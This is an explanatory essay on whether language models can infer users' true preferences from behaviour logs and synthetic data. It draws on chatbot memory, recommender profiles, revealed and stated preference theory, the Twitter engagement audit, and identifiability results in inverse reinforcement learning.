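# Do Language Models Trained on Synthetic Data Infer the Preferences Users Really Have?

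## Inferring preferences from what people do

Preference inference means trying to work out what a person likes or wants from a record of what they have done. Shops, streaming services and social networks have done this for decades, mostly by representing each customer as a list of numbers. Language models now describe preferences in words. Given a history of clicks, purchases or chats, a model writes a description such as "prefers short answers" or "enjoys heavy metal", which other software then uses.

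Google gave an example of how this can go wrong when it launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the system finds hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and infers that the user loves golf, when the user actually goes there out of love for their son. Woodward, a vice president at Google, suggests that the user correct the mistake by telling Gemini "I don't like golf".

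The photos in this story are genuine, and a system that predicted another visit to the course next weekend would probably be right. It would be wrong if it predicted that the user would accept a friend's offer of a round of golf on a weekend when the son was away. The photos provide no evidence about what the user would do on such a weekend.

A *behavioural log* is a set of events, E = {e₁, …, e_T}, where T is the number of events and each event records one thing the user did, such as playing a song, buying a book or giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up. A *preference description*, d, states in ordinary language what the user prefers. Preference inference takes E and returns d. In the golf case, E is the photos, with their times and places, and d is "loves golf".

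A log of this sort shows what someone did but often not why, or for whom. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical paper on the feature, lists several errors that can result. The model might use a receipt to suggest heavy metal concerts to someone who bought the tickets as a birthday present for their brother. It might recommend the next book in a series to someone who bought the first one and returned it the next day. The paper also lists a different kind of error, "tunnel vision", in which the assistant misuses an accurate description of the user, as when a fan of coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary full of coffee shops.

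### Where systems do this now

Chatbot memory is probably the most familiar case. ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024. At first it stored facts mainly when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced a more capable version in 2026, with a summary page where users can read and correct what the system has concluded. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 96% of 2,050 stored memories were created without the user asking. Gemini, Claude and Copilot also have memories, and they too can draw the wrong conclusion from what a user asks. In an example from Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a parent who asks about a child's possible ADHD may get productivity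 advice weeks later that assumes the parent has trouble paying attention.

OpenAI describes one way to test whether its memory follows preferences. A user who has said "I'm vegetarian" asks for meal ideas, and the evaluation checks whether the suggestions suit a vegetarian. This is a sensible test of whether the model uses what people tell it, but it would not catch the golf error, because the user in that story never told it anything about golf.

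Recommender profiles are the second place, and companies have recently begun to show them to users. Spotify defines its Taste Profile as its "interpretation of your taste", based on what people play and how they play it. Listeners can exclude a playlist or a single track from the profile, and Spotify gives children's songs and sleep sounds as examples. As in the golf case, a parent may be playing the music for someone else. In 2026 Spotify also announced a test version of an editable profile, starting with paying subscribers in New Zealand. According to Spotify's *Taste Profile* help page, the app shows an AI-generated summary of listening habits, and the listener types in what to adjust. Excluding a lullaby removes events from E, whereas typing a correction changes how the system interprets them.

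Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a similar feature. Users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and can ask for more or less of any topic. The feature began with short videos, and since June 2026 it has also covered the main feed and the Explore page.

The third place is less visible to the public. Researchers are training language models solely to describe users' preferences for other models. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an inference model to turn the available signals about a user into a short summary, which a generator then reads together with a new request to write the answer. Because the summary is plain text, developers can give it to a different generator, including a commercial model whose inner workings they cannot access. The summary also cuts the amount of user material the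 generator must read by up to a factor of ten.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) make the same case for text over lists of numbers in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*. Their model updates its text summary of a user as new behaviour comes in, and the summary can move between services, so a music app could use what was learned from someone's film history. They add that people can inspect and edit a text profile. This is a real advantage, but it also makes accuracy more important, because "loves golf" is a claim the user could dispute, unlike a list of 512 numbers, and any mistake would carry over to other apps.

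### From choices to values

Logs come in many formats, so researchers often convert them into *pairwise choices*, in which the user had options A and B and took A. Liu and colleagues write each event as a triple of the preferred item, the item passed over and the context. In a chat, the pair might be an answer the user liked and one they disliked. On a shopping or news site, it might be an item the user clicked and another that the site displayed but the user didn't click. The conversion involves some guesswork, since a person may not click an article because they dislike it, because they have read it elsewhere, or because they never scrolled that far.

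The standard mathematical account of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each option a value, v, and makes the probability of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

Suppose a user values a short answer at 2 and a long answer at 1. The difference is 1, so the probability of choosing the short answer is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. With equal values the probability would be 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it would be about 0.95. An observer who sees the user choose the short answer 73 times out of 100 can apply the formula in reverse and conclude that the difference in value is about 1. Values of 12 and 11 would produce the same choices, because only the difference matters.

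This model can generate the choices of a *simulated user*, a program or prompted model that plays a person. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), simulated users choose among food recommendations this way, based on their preferences for more or less spice and for plant or animal protein. The experiments also include users who choose without randomness. The same formula can also be used in training. Chen and colleagues score a summary with a logistic function of the difference between two numbers, one for the answer the user preferred and one for the answer the user rejected. The score improves when the summary helps the generator distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one.

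In the Bradley-Terry model, value summarizes what someone tends to choose. In the golf case, the model would correctly give a Saturday at the course a high value, because the user keeps choosing it. But it can't represent whether that value comes from the golf or from the son.

Unlike a numerical value, which directly gives the likelihood of a choice, a preference described in words has to be turned into a prediction. This is usually done by a *judge model*, a language model that is given a preference description and two options and predicts which one the described user would prefer. (Judge models also score whole answers.) The prediction is naturally tested on a *held-out choice*, which is a choice by the same user that the inferring model was not given when it wrote the description. Liu and colleagues build this test into training. Their reward for a summary is the probability that another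 model, given the summary, assigns to the option the user actually took. If that model assigns 80% to the article the user clicked, the reward is 0.8.

Developers like this arrangement because nobody has to decide what the user "really" prefers, and it can run hundreds of thousands of times. But the inference "loves golf" would receive a high reward for every weekend on which the son wanted to play.

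### Why so much of the data is synthetic

In this field, *synthetic data* means training data in which a model or a program produced at least one of the user, the behaviour or the preference label. Liu and colleagues had a language model write preference summaries from existing datasets, including records of book shopping and news reading, which gave them 540,000 training examples. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a strong "teacher" model predicts how a user would respond to an item, and its most probable answer becomes the label. In *Accelerating Personalization Signal Learning via Synthetic Data*, Parveen, Kang and colleagues, working on Amazon's Alexa, generated all three. They had models invent people with 130 attributes each, play those people in conversations with an assistant, and then extract the interests that the conversations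 revealed.

The most obvious reason to use synthetic data is privacy, since the logs that reveal most about people are the ones they least want to share. Woodward states that Gemini does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, though it does train on some prompts and responses. Another reason is that real data is scarce. Parveen and colleagues say that real interactions are sparse and cover a narrow range of topics, and paying people to label preferences is expensive. Their model also did better when trained on invented people than on real ones. On a test set of real, de-identified customer data, its precision (the share of extracted interests that were sound) was 5 percentage points higher, and its recall (the share of relevant information it captured) was 8 points higher.

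The remaining reason, and the most important one for judging these systems, is that an experimenter can decide a simulated user's preferences in advance. Parveen and colleagues write that real customers' true interests are "rarely observable". In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 plays a person who talks to a household robot. The prompt gives the model a fixed profile, states that it has no other preferences, and forbids it to invent any. When asked about anything else, the model has to say that it doesn't much care. A preference assigned in advance is a *planted preference*, and an experimenter can compare the robot's conclusions with it. *Towards Realistic Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of 1,300 preferences across 100 user profiles, with some preferences stated outright and others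 only implied.

Not all synthetic data have this property. A teacher model infers its labels from the same kind of evidence that the student will see. If the teacher infers "loves golf" from the golf photos, the student learns that this is the right answer.

### Three questions about a description

"This model infers preferences accurately" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

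A description fits the log if the events support it, and a reader who has only the log can check this. "Loves golf" fits reasonably well. Much of the Alexa evaluation tests this kind of fit. Parveen and colleagues counted an extracted interest as sound if it reflected a meaningful interest rather than a routine request, and if the user had either stated it or left enough evidence for it in the history. To measure recall, they had a language model answer a questionnaire about each customer from that customer's interactions, and used its answers as the standard. If the interactions are misleading, as the golf photos are, the standard will contain the same mistake.

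A description of a user's preferences can also be tested on whether it predicts new choices, using held-out choices or judge models. This test is harder to pass, since a description can summarise past choices well and still fail to predict later ones. When the judge grades whole answers, however, a model can score well without learning what the user prefers. *APM* (2026), a test of whether models adapt their style to individual users, identifies two ways this can happen. A model that always writes long, polite, cautious answers may score well whoever the user is, and a model can rely on stereotypes about what certain kinds of people like. *APM* links users' attributes to their preferences at random, so that stereotypes don't help and the model has to learn from the conversations.

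Another test is whether the inferred preference is true of the person. "Loves golf" fails this test, though it did well on the other two. A model that looked at the golf photos and wrote "likes coffee" might be right by luck, with nothing in the log to support it. *Recovery* means agreement between the inferred preference and the one the user holds, beyond success at predicting choices. Measuring it requires evidence from outside the log. For a simulated user, this is the planted profile, while for a real user it is some other source, most obviously the person's own word. Parveen and colleagues showed 115 users the interests that their model had inferred about them, and the users marked more than 85% as accurate.

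## Which preferences count as a user's true ones

In the golf case, hardly anyone would doubt what the user prefers once the son comes into the story. But the facts about a person often support different conclusions. Someone may watch short videos for two hours every night, tell a friend that the app is a waste of time, delete it on New Year's Day and reinstall it a week later. A model could describe this person as "loves short videos" or as "wants to spend less time on short videos", with evidence for both.

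Which description of a user's preferences is correct depends on what "preference" means. It could mean what a person chooses, says they want, would endorse on reflection, or wants in a particular context. A person may also have no settled preference until somebody asks.

### What people choose

*Revealed preference* equates what people prefer with what they choose. If someone takes A when they could have had B, they reveal a preference for A over B. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this approach in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the aim was to define preferences by choices, without referring to mental states. An economist could then study tea drinkers without knowing how much they enjoy tea.

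Samuelson's main requirement is consistency. Someone who picks A when B is available must never pick B when A is available. A shopper who buys tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, with the same budget and prices, breaks this rule. A stronger version also rules out cycles, such as choosing tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the stronger version is all that the theory needs. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem in terms of a utility function, which gives each bundle of goods a score. A shopper's purchases fit some continuous utility function that rises with quantity if, and only if, they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. (A preference is strict if the shopper passed over something cheaper than what they bought.)

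Users in real logs routinely break these rules. The user in the Bradley-Terry example picks the long answer 27 times out of 100, and the model treats those choices as randomness, not as a sign that the user has no preference. Real users also don't always repeat their earlier choices, which limits how well any model can predict them.

If preferences are just patterns of choice, a description that predicts every choice a user would make is correct, and there is nothing more to discover. This standard is stricter than it may appear, because the description must also predict what the user would do if circumstances changed. If a user plays golf on Saturdays only to be with their son, "loves golf" is wrong because it predicts that they would also play when he is away.

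The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has criticised this approach for decades. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argues that it presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because there are other ways to learn about preferences, such as asking people. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one. An egoist and an altruist who choose consistently will both appear to be maximising their own utility.

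Sen distinguishes sympathy, where another person's happiness makes you happier, from commitment, where you act on a principle or an obligation even if it leaves you worse off. Photos of the parent at the golf course would look the same whether the parent loved the son's company or was bored for four hours and kept going because of a promise. Habit causes a similar problem, since a listener may play the same album every morning only because it is at the top of the screen.

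The golf case also shows why consistency is hard to judge. Given the choice between playing golf and staying in, the user plays when the son is home and stays in when the son is away. This breaks Samuelson's rule unless golf with the son and golf alone count as different options, and an observer can only say they do after learning that the son matters. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues more generally that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals, values or norms.

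Most economists have not followed Samuelson in defining preferences as choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that preferences are real mental states, even though, like electrons, they can't be observed directly. On this view, a description of someone's preferences can predict their behaviour well and still be false. Recovering a user's preferences is more than predicting their behaviour successfully only if a view like this is right.

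### Why heavy use need not show that a user values a product

Imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a mathematical model of people using online platforms. It rests on four premises:

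1. Two decision-makers share control of the user's behaviour. System 1 is impulsive and system 2 thinks ahead. System 2's preferences are the user's actual preferences.
2. System 2 benefits from the content for a while and then has had enough. Until then, each item is worth v̄ to it on average, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, which is what the user could have gained by doing something else.
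3. System 1 reacts faster than system 2. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next item, whether or not system 2 wants to leave.
4. The platform observes how long the session lasts, but not how much system 2 benefits.

The expected length of a session, T, and its expected net benefit to system 2, S, are then:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

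In each formula, the first term covers the items the user consumes before system 2 wants to stop. The second term covers the items after that, which lengthen the session but reduce the benefit. If S would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, so T and S are both zero.

Suppose v̄ is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The average session lasts 5 items and has a net benefit of 5. If the platform finds content that stays interesting for longer, raising q to 0.875, sessions grow to 8 items and the benefit rises to 8. If it instead keeps q at 0.8 and adds cliffhangers that raise p to 0.75, sessions also grow to 8 items, but the benefit falls to 2. The platform can't tell from session length alone which change it has made.

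If the platform keeps raising p, sessions grow to 10 items, where the user's benefit reaches zero. Any further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, sessions are always longest where the user gets no net benefit. This could explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

A platform can make this mistake even if it wants its users to be happy, as the one in the model does, because it infers their happiness from their behaviour. Heavy use is not necessarily a bad sign, though. If content becomes both more tempting and more worthwhile, longer sessions can accompany greater benefit, at least up to a point. In the model, System 2 decides whether to open the app, so a return visit the next day may be better evidence of benefit than another hour of scrolling. That assumes people can foresee how long they will stay. Someone who always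 plans on five minutes may keep returning to an app that does them no good.

The most debatable premise is that system 2's preferences are the user's true ones. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt it as a point of view and acknowledge that one could instead describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. Someone who enjoys the videos every night, and feels guilty only when answering a survey, might fairly object that the guilt is no more authentic than the enjoyment.

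### What people say they want

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, such as in a survey, in a settings menu or in conversation with a chatbot. The largest direct comparison here between stated preferences and what engagement-based systems select comes from Twitter, now X. In 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users whether they wanted to see the tweets the algorithm picked.

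The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

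Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. A model that relied on time spent would infer that users wanted the algorithm's feed. Users' ratings only weakly support that inference overall, and they contradict it for political tweets.

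The audit compares two feeds. It does not show that individual users clicked on tweets they said they didn't want, because the extension hid the tweets while collecting them, so there were no clicks to compare with the ratings. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit captured each feed at a single moment. A later experiment followed people for two months and surveyed them every week (Northwestern University, 2026). One of its feeds, which gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, reduced exposure to toxic content, and users enjoyed the platform as much as before.

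Stated preferences also have drawbacks as a guide to what users truly want. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets that person rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. It contained about as much hostility towards the other side. The researchers warn that ranking by stated preference could reinforce what people already believe.

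Statements can also conflict with each other. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model asks people questions to find out what they want. The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles people would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions for up to five minutes, while others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. The participants then judged new examples, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers.

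GPT-4's predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information about the person. This may have been noise, but Li and colleagues also found people whose rules didn't match their judgements. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted "user@domain.edu".

This participant most likely wasn't thinking about universities when they wrote the rule. If so, their judgement is better evidence than the rule, and a model that followed the rule exactly would reject addresses the user wants to accept. But the participant may have meant the rule and judged the example carelessly. They gave both within a short time, and neither is obviously their true preference.

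A sincere and correct statement of preference can still be too general to show what someone wants. Li and colleagues point out that someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may want to follow professional matches or improve their own serve. People can also be wrong about why they chose something, and some will defend a choice they never made.

### What people would endorse on reflection

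One way to settle the email case would be to show the participant the conflict and ask what they think now. They might add .edu to the rule or decide that they shouldn't have accepted the address. A *reflective preference* is the preference someone would endorse after learning the relevant facts, noticing any conflicts among their choices and statements, and thinking it over. Kleinberg and colleagues use something close to this idea when they treat system 2's preferences as the actual ones.

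A thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why reflection might matter. A person has an implanted device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week they may turn it up by one setting, which adds a negligible amount of pain and earns them $10,000, but they can never turn it down. Each increase seems worthwhile. Eventually the person is in so much pain that they would give up the whole fortune to return to zero, yet a log of their choices would contain only decisions to turn the device up. Repeatedly choosing to watch one more video has a somewhat similar structure, with much lower stakes.

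Reflective preferences are appealing as a definition but hard to observe, and survey answers are only a rough substitute. In the Twitter audit, for example, participants rated about twenty tweets in a row, and the researchers could not rule out that some got tired. Better evidence might come from showing people how they spent their time and then asking again, or from seeing whether they set a time limit and keep it.

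It is also unclear how much reflection is enough, or when it should take place. Sen, crediting the philosopher Derek Parfit, notes that people may judge their future interests differently today than they will when the time comes. For example, someone who plans in January to give up short videos may be glad in March that they didn't.

### What people want in a particular context

Some apparent conflicts disappear if a preference can depend on the situation. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models can infer such preferences, defines a *contextual preference* as a value, requirement or constraint that a user holds when a particular factor is present, such as a person, place, tool or activity. In one of its examples, a researcher who wants help with a paper prefers to emphasise classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen, who has objected to computational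 methods in the past, but wants to include computational methods when the co-author is Dr. Park, who favours them. The description "prefers classical methods" is therefore accurate only when the researcher is writing with Dr. Chen.

The golf user fits this definition well. "Plays golf when the son wants to" explains both the busy and the quiet Saturdays, and it removes the apparent violation of Samuelson's rule.

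The test contains 756 histories of conversations between simulated users and an assistant. In a third of them, the user holds an opposite preference in a different context. In another third, the user once held the opposite preference in the same context but changed their mind. Kim and colleagues tested ten models, all now old, and none exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall in inferring which preference applied to a new request.

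Outside a test of this kind, it can be hard to tell a change of mind from a change of context. Sen similarly notes that, for choices in general, the passage of time makes it difficult to distinguish inconsistency from changing tastes. An observer who may add any context they like can also make every log look consistent, for example by assuming that the participant in the GATE study accepts .edu addresses only in the afternoon. A contextual preference is worth believing if it predicts what happens the next time the context changes. Kim and colleagues keep the problem manageable by assuming that a single factor matters in each conversation, but plans for a family Saturday may depend on the son, the weather and a promise all at once.

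### When there may be no preference to find

All the definitions so far assume that the person has a preference before anyone tries to measure it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences when asked. Their best-known evidence comes from experiments with pairs of bets that have the same average payoff, such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90. Many people choose the likelier win, but when asked to price each bet, many of the same people put a higher price on the long shot. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, and pricing to the amount of money. If both are reasonable ways of asking, there may be no fact about which bet the person "really" prefers.

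The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between ways preferences can be incomplete. Sometimes a person hasn't thought about the options, and reflection would lead them to one answer. In other cases they could settle on any of several answers, or the options may be too different for them to compare. People often don't need a full ranking. Someone who knows which of five objects they like best doesn't have to rank the other four. But if a researcher makes them choose between two of those four, the choice will look like any other preference in the dataset.

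The usual reply is that many preferences are much more stable than this. A committed vegetarian will turn down a steak when choosing from a menu, give it a low rating in a survey, and refuse to pay for it. People have little reason to hold a firm preference between two bets with the same average payoff.

The GATE study offers some support for this reply. Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's later judgements. For each test question, about the same proportion of people answered yes whether they had talked to GPT-4 or written a paragraph. This compares groups, so it could miss individuals who shifted in opposite directions. Still, it suggests that how people are asked doesn't always determine their answers. It therefore makes sense to ask in more than one way, and to expect a model to recover only the preferences that stay the same each time.

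These distinctions mostly disappear with simulated users, because their choices and statements both follow from the planted preference. Recovering that preference shows that a model can do so when the different kinds of evidence agree. With real people, the evidence may conflict, so anyone who tests a preference description has to decide which meaning of "true preference" to test.

| Meaning of "true preference" | What would count as evidence | What that evidence misses |
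|---|---|---|
| Revealed: what the person chooses | Held-out choices, including some from situations unlike those in the log | Whether the person acted from desire, duty, habit or impulse |
| Stated: what the person says they want | Survey answers, edits to a profile, ratings of specific items | Cases the person didn't think of, and careless or mistaken answers |
| Reflective: what the person would endorse after thinking it over | Answers given after seeing their own behaviour and any conflicts in it; limits that they set and keep | What they would conclude with more time or information, and enjoyment that they later discount |
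| Contextual: what the person wants when a certain factor is present | Choices or statements that change when that factor changes and the rest of the situation stays the same | Factors that nobody recorded, and changes of mind that look like changes of context |
| Constructed: a preference that forms when someone asks | Answers that differ between choosing, rating and pricing | Whether experience or further thought would produce a stable answer |

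## Why one log fits several different preferences

Even if a researcher has chosen one meaning of "true preference" and the user has a definite preference in that sense, the log may not reveal it, because people who want different things often do the same thing. A preference is *identifiable* if the available behaviour could, in principle, distinguish it from the other candidates. If two users with different preferences would have produced the same log, no model can determine from the log alone which user produced it.

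### Twenty-five possible travellers

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a flight-booking game for *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* in which one player has hidden weights on eight features of a flight, such as its price and airline. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are 390,625 possible sets of weights. A version with two features is enough to show how one log can fit several of them.

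Give every flight a score from 0 to 1 for money saved and another for time saved, so that (0.9, 0.1) is cheap and slow. A user with weights m and t values a flight at

v = m × money saved + t × time saved

and always books the flight with the higher value. If t is negative, the user likes long flights, perhaps because they sleep well on planes. Five possible weights on each feature make 25 candidate users.

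The user first books (0.8, 0.8) over (0.2, 0.2). The chosen flight is better by 0.6 on both features, so the booking shows only that m + t is greater than zero. Ten candidates meet this condition, including (1, −0.5), a preference for longer flights, and (−0.5, 1), a preference for paying more.

Next, the user books (0.9, 0.1) over (0.1, 0.9), accepting a slow flight to save money. This shows that m is greater than t, which leaves four candidates: (1, −0.5), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0).

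Under all four preferences, the user likes saving money and cares more about money than about time, so a description could safely include either claim. "Wants cheap, short flights" is true only under (1, 0.5). Under (1, −0.5) the user wants long flights, and under the other two the user doesn't care about duration. Many people would still accept it as a summary of the log, since the user once chose a flight that was both cheap and short.

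To rule out any of the remaining candidate preferences, the observer needs a choice on which they disagree. One example is (0.5, 0.9) against (0.6, 0.1), where the second flight costs slightly more but is much faster.

| Candidate (m, t) | Value of (0.5, 0.9) | Value of (0.6, 0.1) | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 0.05 | 0.55 | The slow flight |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.60 | The slow flight |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.30 | The slow flight |
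| (1, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.65 | The fast flight |

The user books the fast flight. Only the hypothesis (1, 0.5) still fits the log, so the description "wants cheap, short flights" is now justified. A choice like this, for which rival hypotheses make different predictions, is a *separating choice*.

No choice between flights can distinguish a user with weights (1, 0) from one with weights (0.5, 0). If one flight beats another by d on money saved, the first user values it more by d and the second by d/2. These numbers always have the same sign, so both users always book the same flight. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes error-free choices, so even an unlimited number of such choices could sort the 25 candidates into only 17 groups.

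This changes a little if users make mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model describes. Offered two flights that differ by 0.8 on money saved, the (1, 0) user would book the cheaper one about 69% of the time and the (0.5, 0) user about 60%. But a more careless (1, 0) user could also book it 60% of the time. The frequencies depend on how strong a preference is relative to the user's carelessness, so we can't use them to measure either one separately.

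A longer log doesn't necessarily help either. If every cheap flight on a route is slow, so that the two scores always add up to 1, each booking shows only whether m is greater than t. If the user always takes the cheaper flight, the same ten candidates remain after a thousand bookings as after one. One of them is (−0.5, −1), which describes a user who dislikes saving money but dislikes saving time even more.

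### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with the behaviour and try to work out what reward function could have led to it.

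In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified "degeneracy" as a key issue, meaning that the same behaviour is optimal under many reward functions. One of these is always a reward of zero for everything, since every action then ties for best. As a rule of thumb, they proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the most.

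This rule gives a single answer, but it may be wrong. Among the four travellers who remained after two bookings, the chosen flights beat the rejected ones by a total of 1.5 for (1, −0.5), 1.4 for (1, 0), 1.3 for (1, 0.5) and 0.7 for (0.5, 0), so the rule would pick the first, who likes long flights. A more cautious version, which compares only the narrowest win for each traveller, would pick (1, 0). The third booking rules out both travellers.

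Sequences of choices add another ambiguity, because people do some things for their own sake and others for what comes next. Take two readers of an online serial, Ana and Ben, who have reached the second-last chapter:

- Ana finds this chapter dull, at −1, but will love the finale, at 3. Stopping at any point costs her nothing.
- Ben enjoys this chapter and the finale equally, at 1 each. But he would hate to stop just before the end, at −2.

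Ana and Ben each assign a total value of 2 to reading both chapters, −1 to reading one and stopping, and 0 to stopping now. They will therefore make the same choices, although only Ana reads on to find out what happens.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general recipe for constructing such pairs. Start with any reward function r, and let h be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Then define

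r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows, and E denotes the average over what might happen. The discount factor, β, is the weight a person gives to the next step's reward compared with this one's. In effect, the recipe pays a bonus on entering a situation and takes it back on leaving. Ben's rewards are Ana's with a bonus of 2 for reaching the finale (and β equal to 1). Behaviour is the same under r and r′ whatever h is, so an observer has infinitely many reward functions to choose from.

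If the author cancelled the finale, Ana would stop reading immediately, but Ben would still read the chapter he enjoys. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their reward function up to a constant, provided the observer knows how the person's rewards translate into choices.

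When researchers can't change the environment, they usually add an assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a study of real readers of serial fiction in which Lee and colleagues assumed that leaving the story is worth exactly zero, which would rule out Ben. Rawat and Rust point out that a wrong assumption of this kind can still fit the behaviour perfectly. If the reader were Ben, the method would infer Ana's preferences, match every entry in the log, and then make the wrong prediction when the author cancelled the finale.

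Choices also depend on what people believe. A traveller may book the slow flight because they think the airline often cancels the fast one. Economists commonly deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Occasionally they can instead assume what people want and infer what they believe. In research on professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, the investigators assumed that players want to win, and inferred from their serves what they believed about their chances.

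*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that two standard explanations of inconsistent choices predict exactly the same logs. In one, people choose what they like best at that moment, but their tastes fluctuate for reasons the log doesn't record. In the other, people put some value on varying their choices. A user who usually picks short answers might therefore want long ones in certain moods, or might like variety. A chatbot could reasonably treat these users differently, but it can't distinguish them by their choices alone.

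### When the user may be irrational

So far, the users have mostly chosen what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without assuming this. They set up the problem as follows:

1. The observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and how the world would respond. Collecting more behaviour can't help.
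2. The person has a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns rewards into behaviour, π. In symbols, p(R) = π. The planner covers everything about how well the person pursues what they want, including their biases.
3. The observer doesn't know p or R, and at first makes no assumptions about either.

Under these conditions, every reward function R fits π, because there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. For example, the three flight bookings are equally consistent with a (1, 0.5) user who always books the flight they like most and a (−1, −0.5) user who always books the flight they like least.

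An obvious reply is that the second explanation is absurdly contrived, and that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. By this measure, three useless explanations do extremely well:

- The person wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
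- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do in each situation, and always fails.

Any explanation of the behaviour has to contain enough information to generate it. Each of these explanations adds only a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour, so no other explanation can be much shorter. An explanation with the true preferences reversed is also about as simple as the true one, because it only takes a minus sign in the reward function and another in the planner. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is one character long.

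Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that a sensible explanation would be longer than the useless ones. It would have to specify a person's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, but the argument can hold without it. If the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is about as long as the useless ones, so the observer still has no reason to choose it.

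The theorem is correct but easy to overinterpret, because it allows for travellers who consistently book the flights they hate, which is implausible. To exclude them, we need only assume that users book the flight they value more at least slightly more often than the other one. An observer who could watch the user face each of the three flight choices many times could then still identify (1, 0.5).

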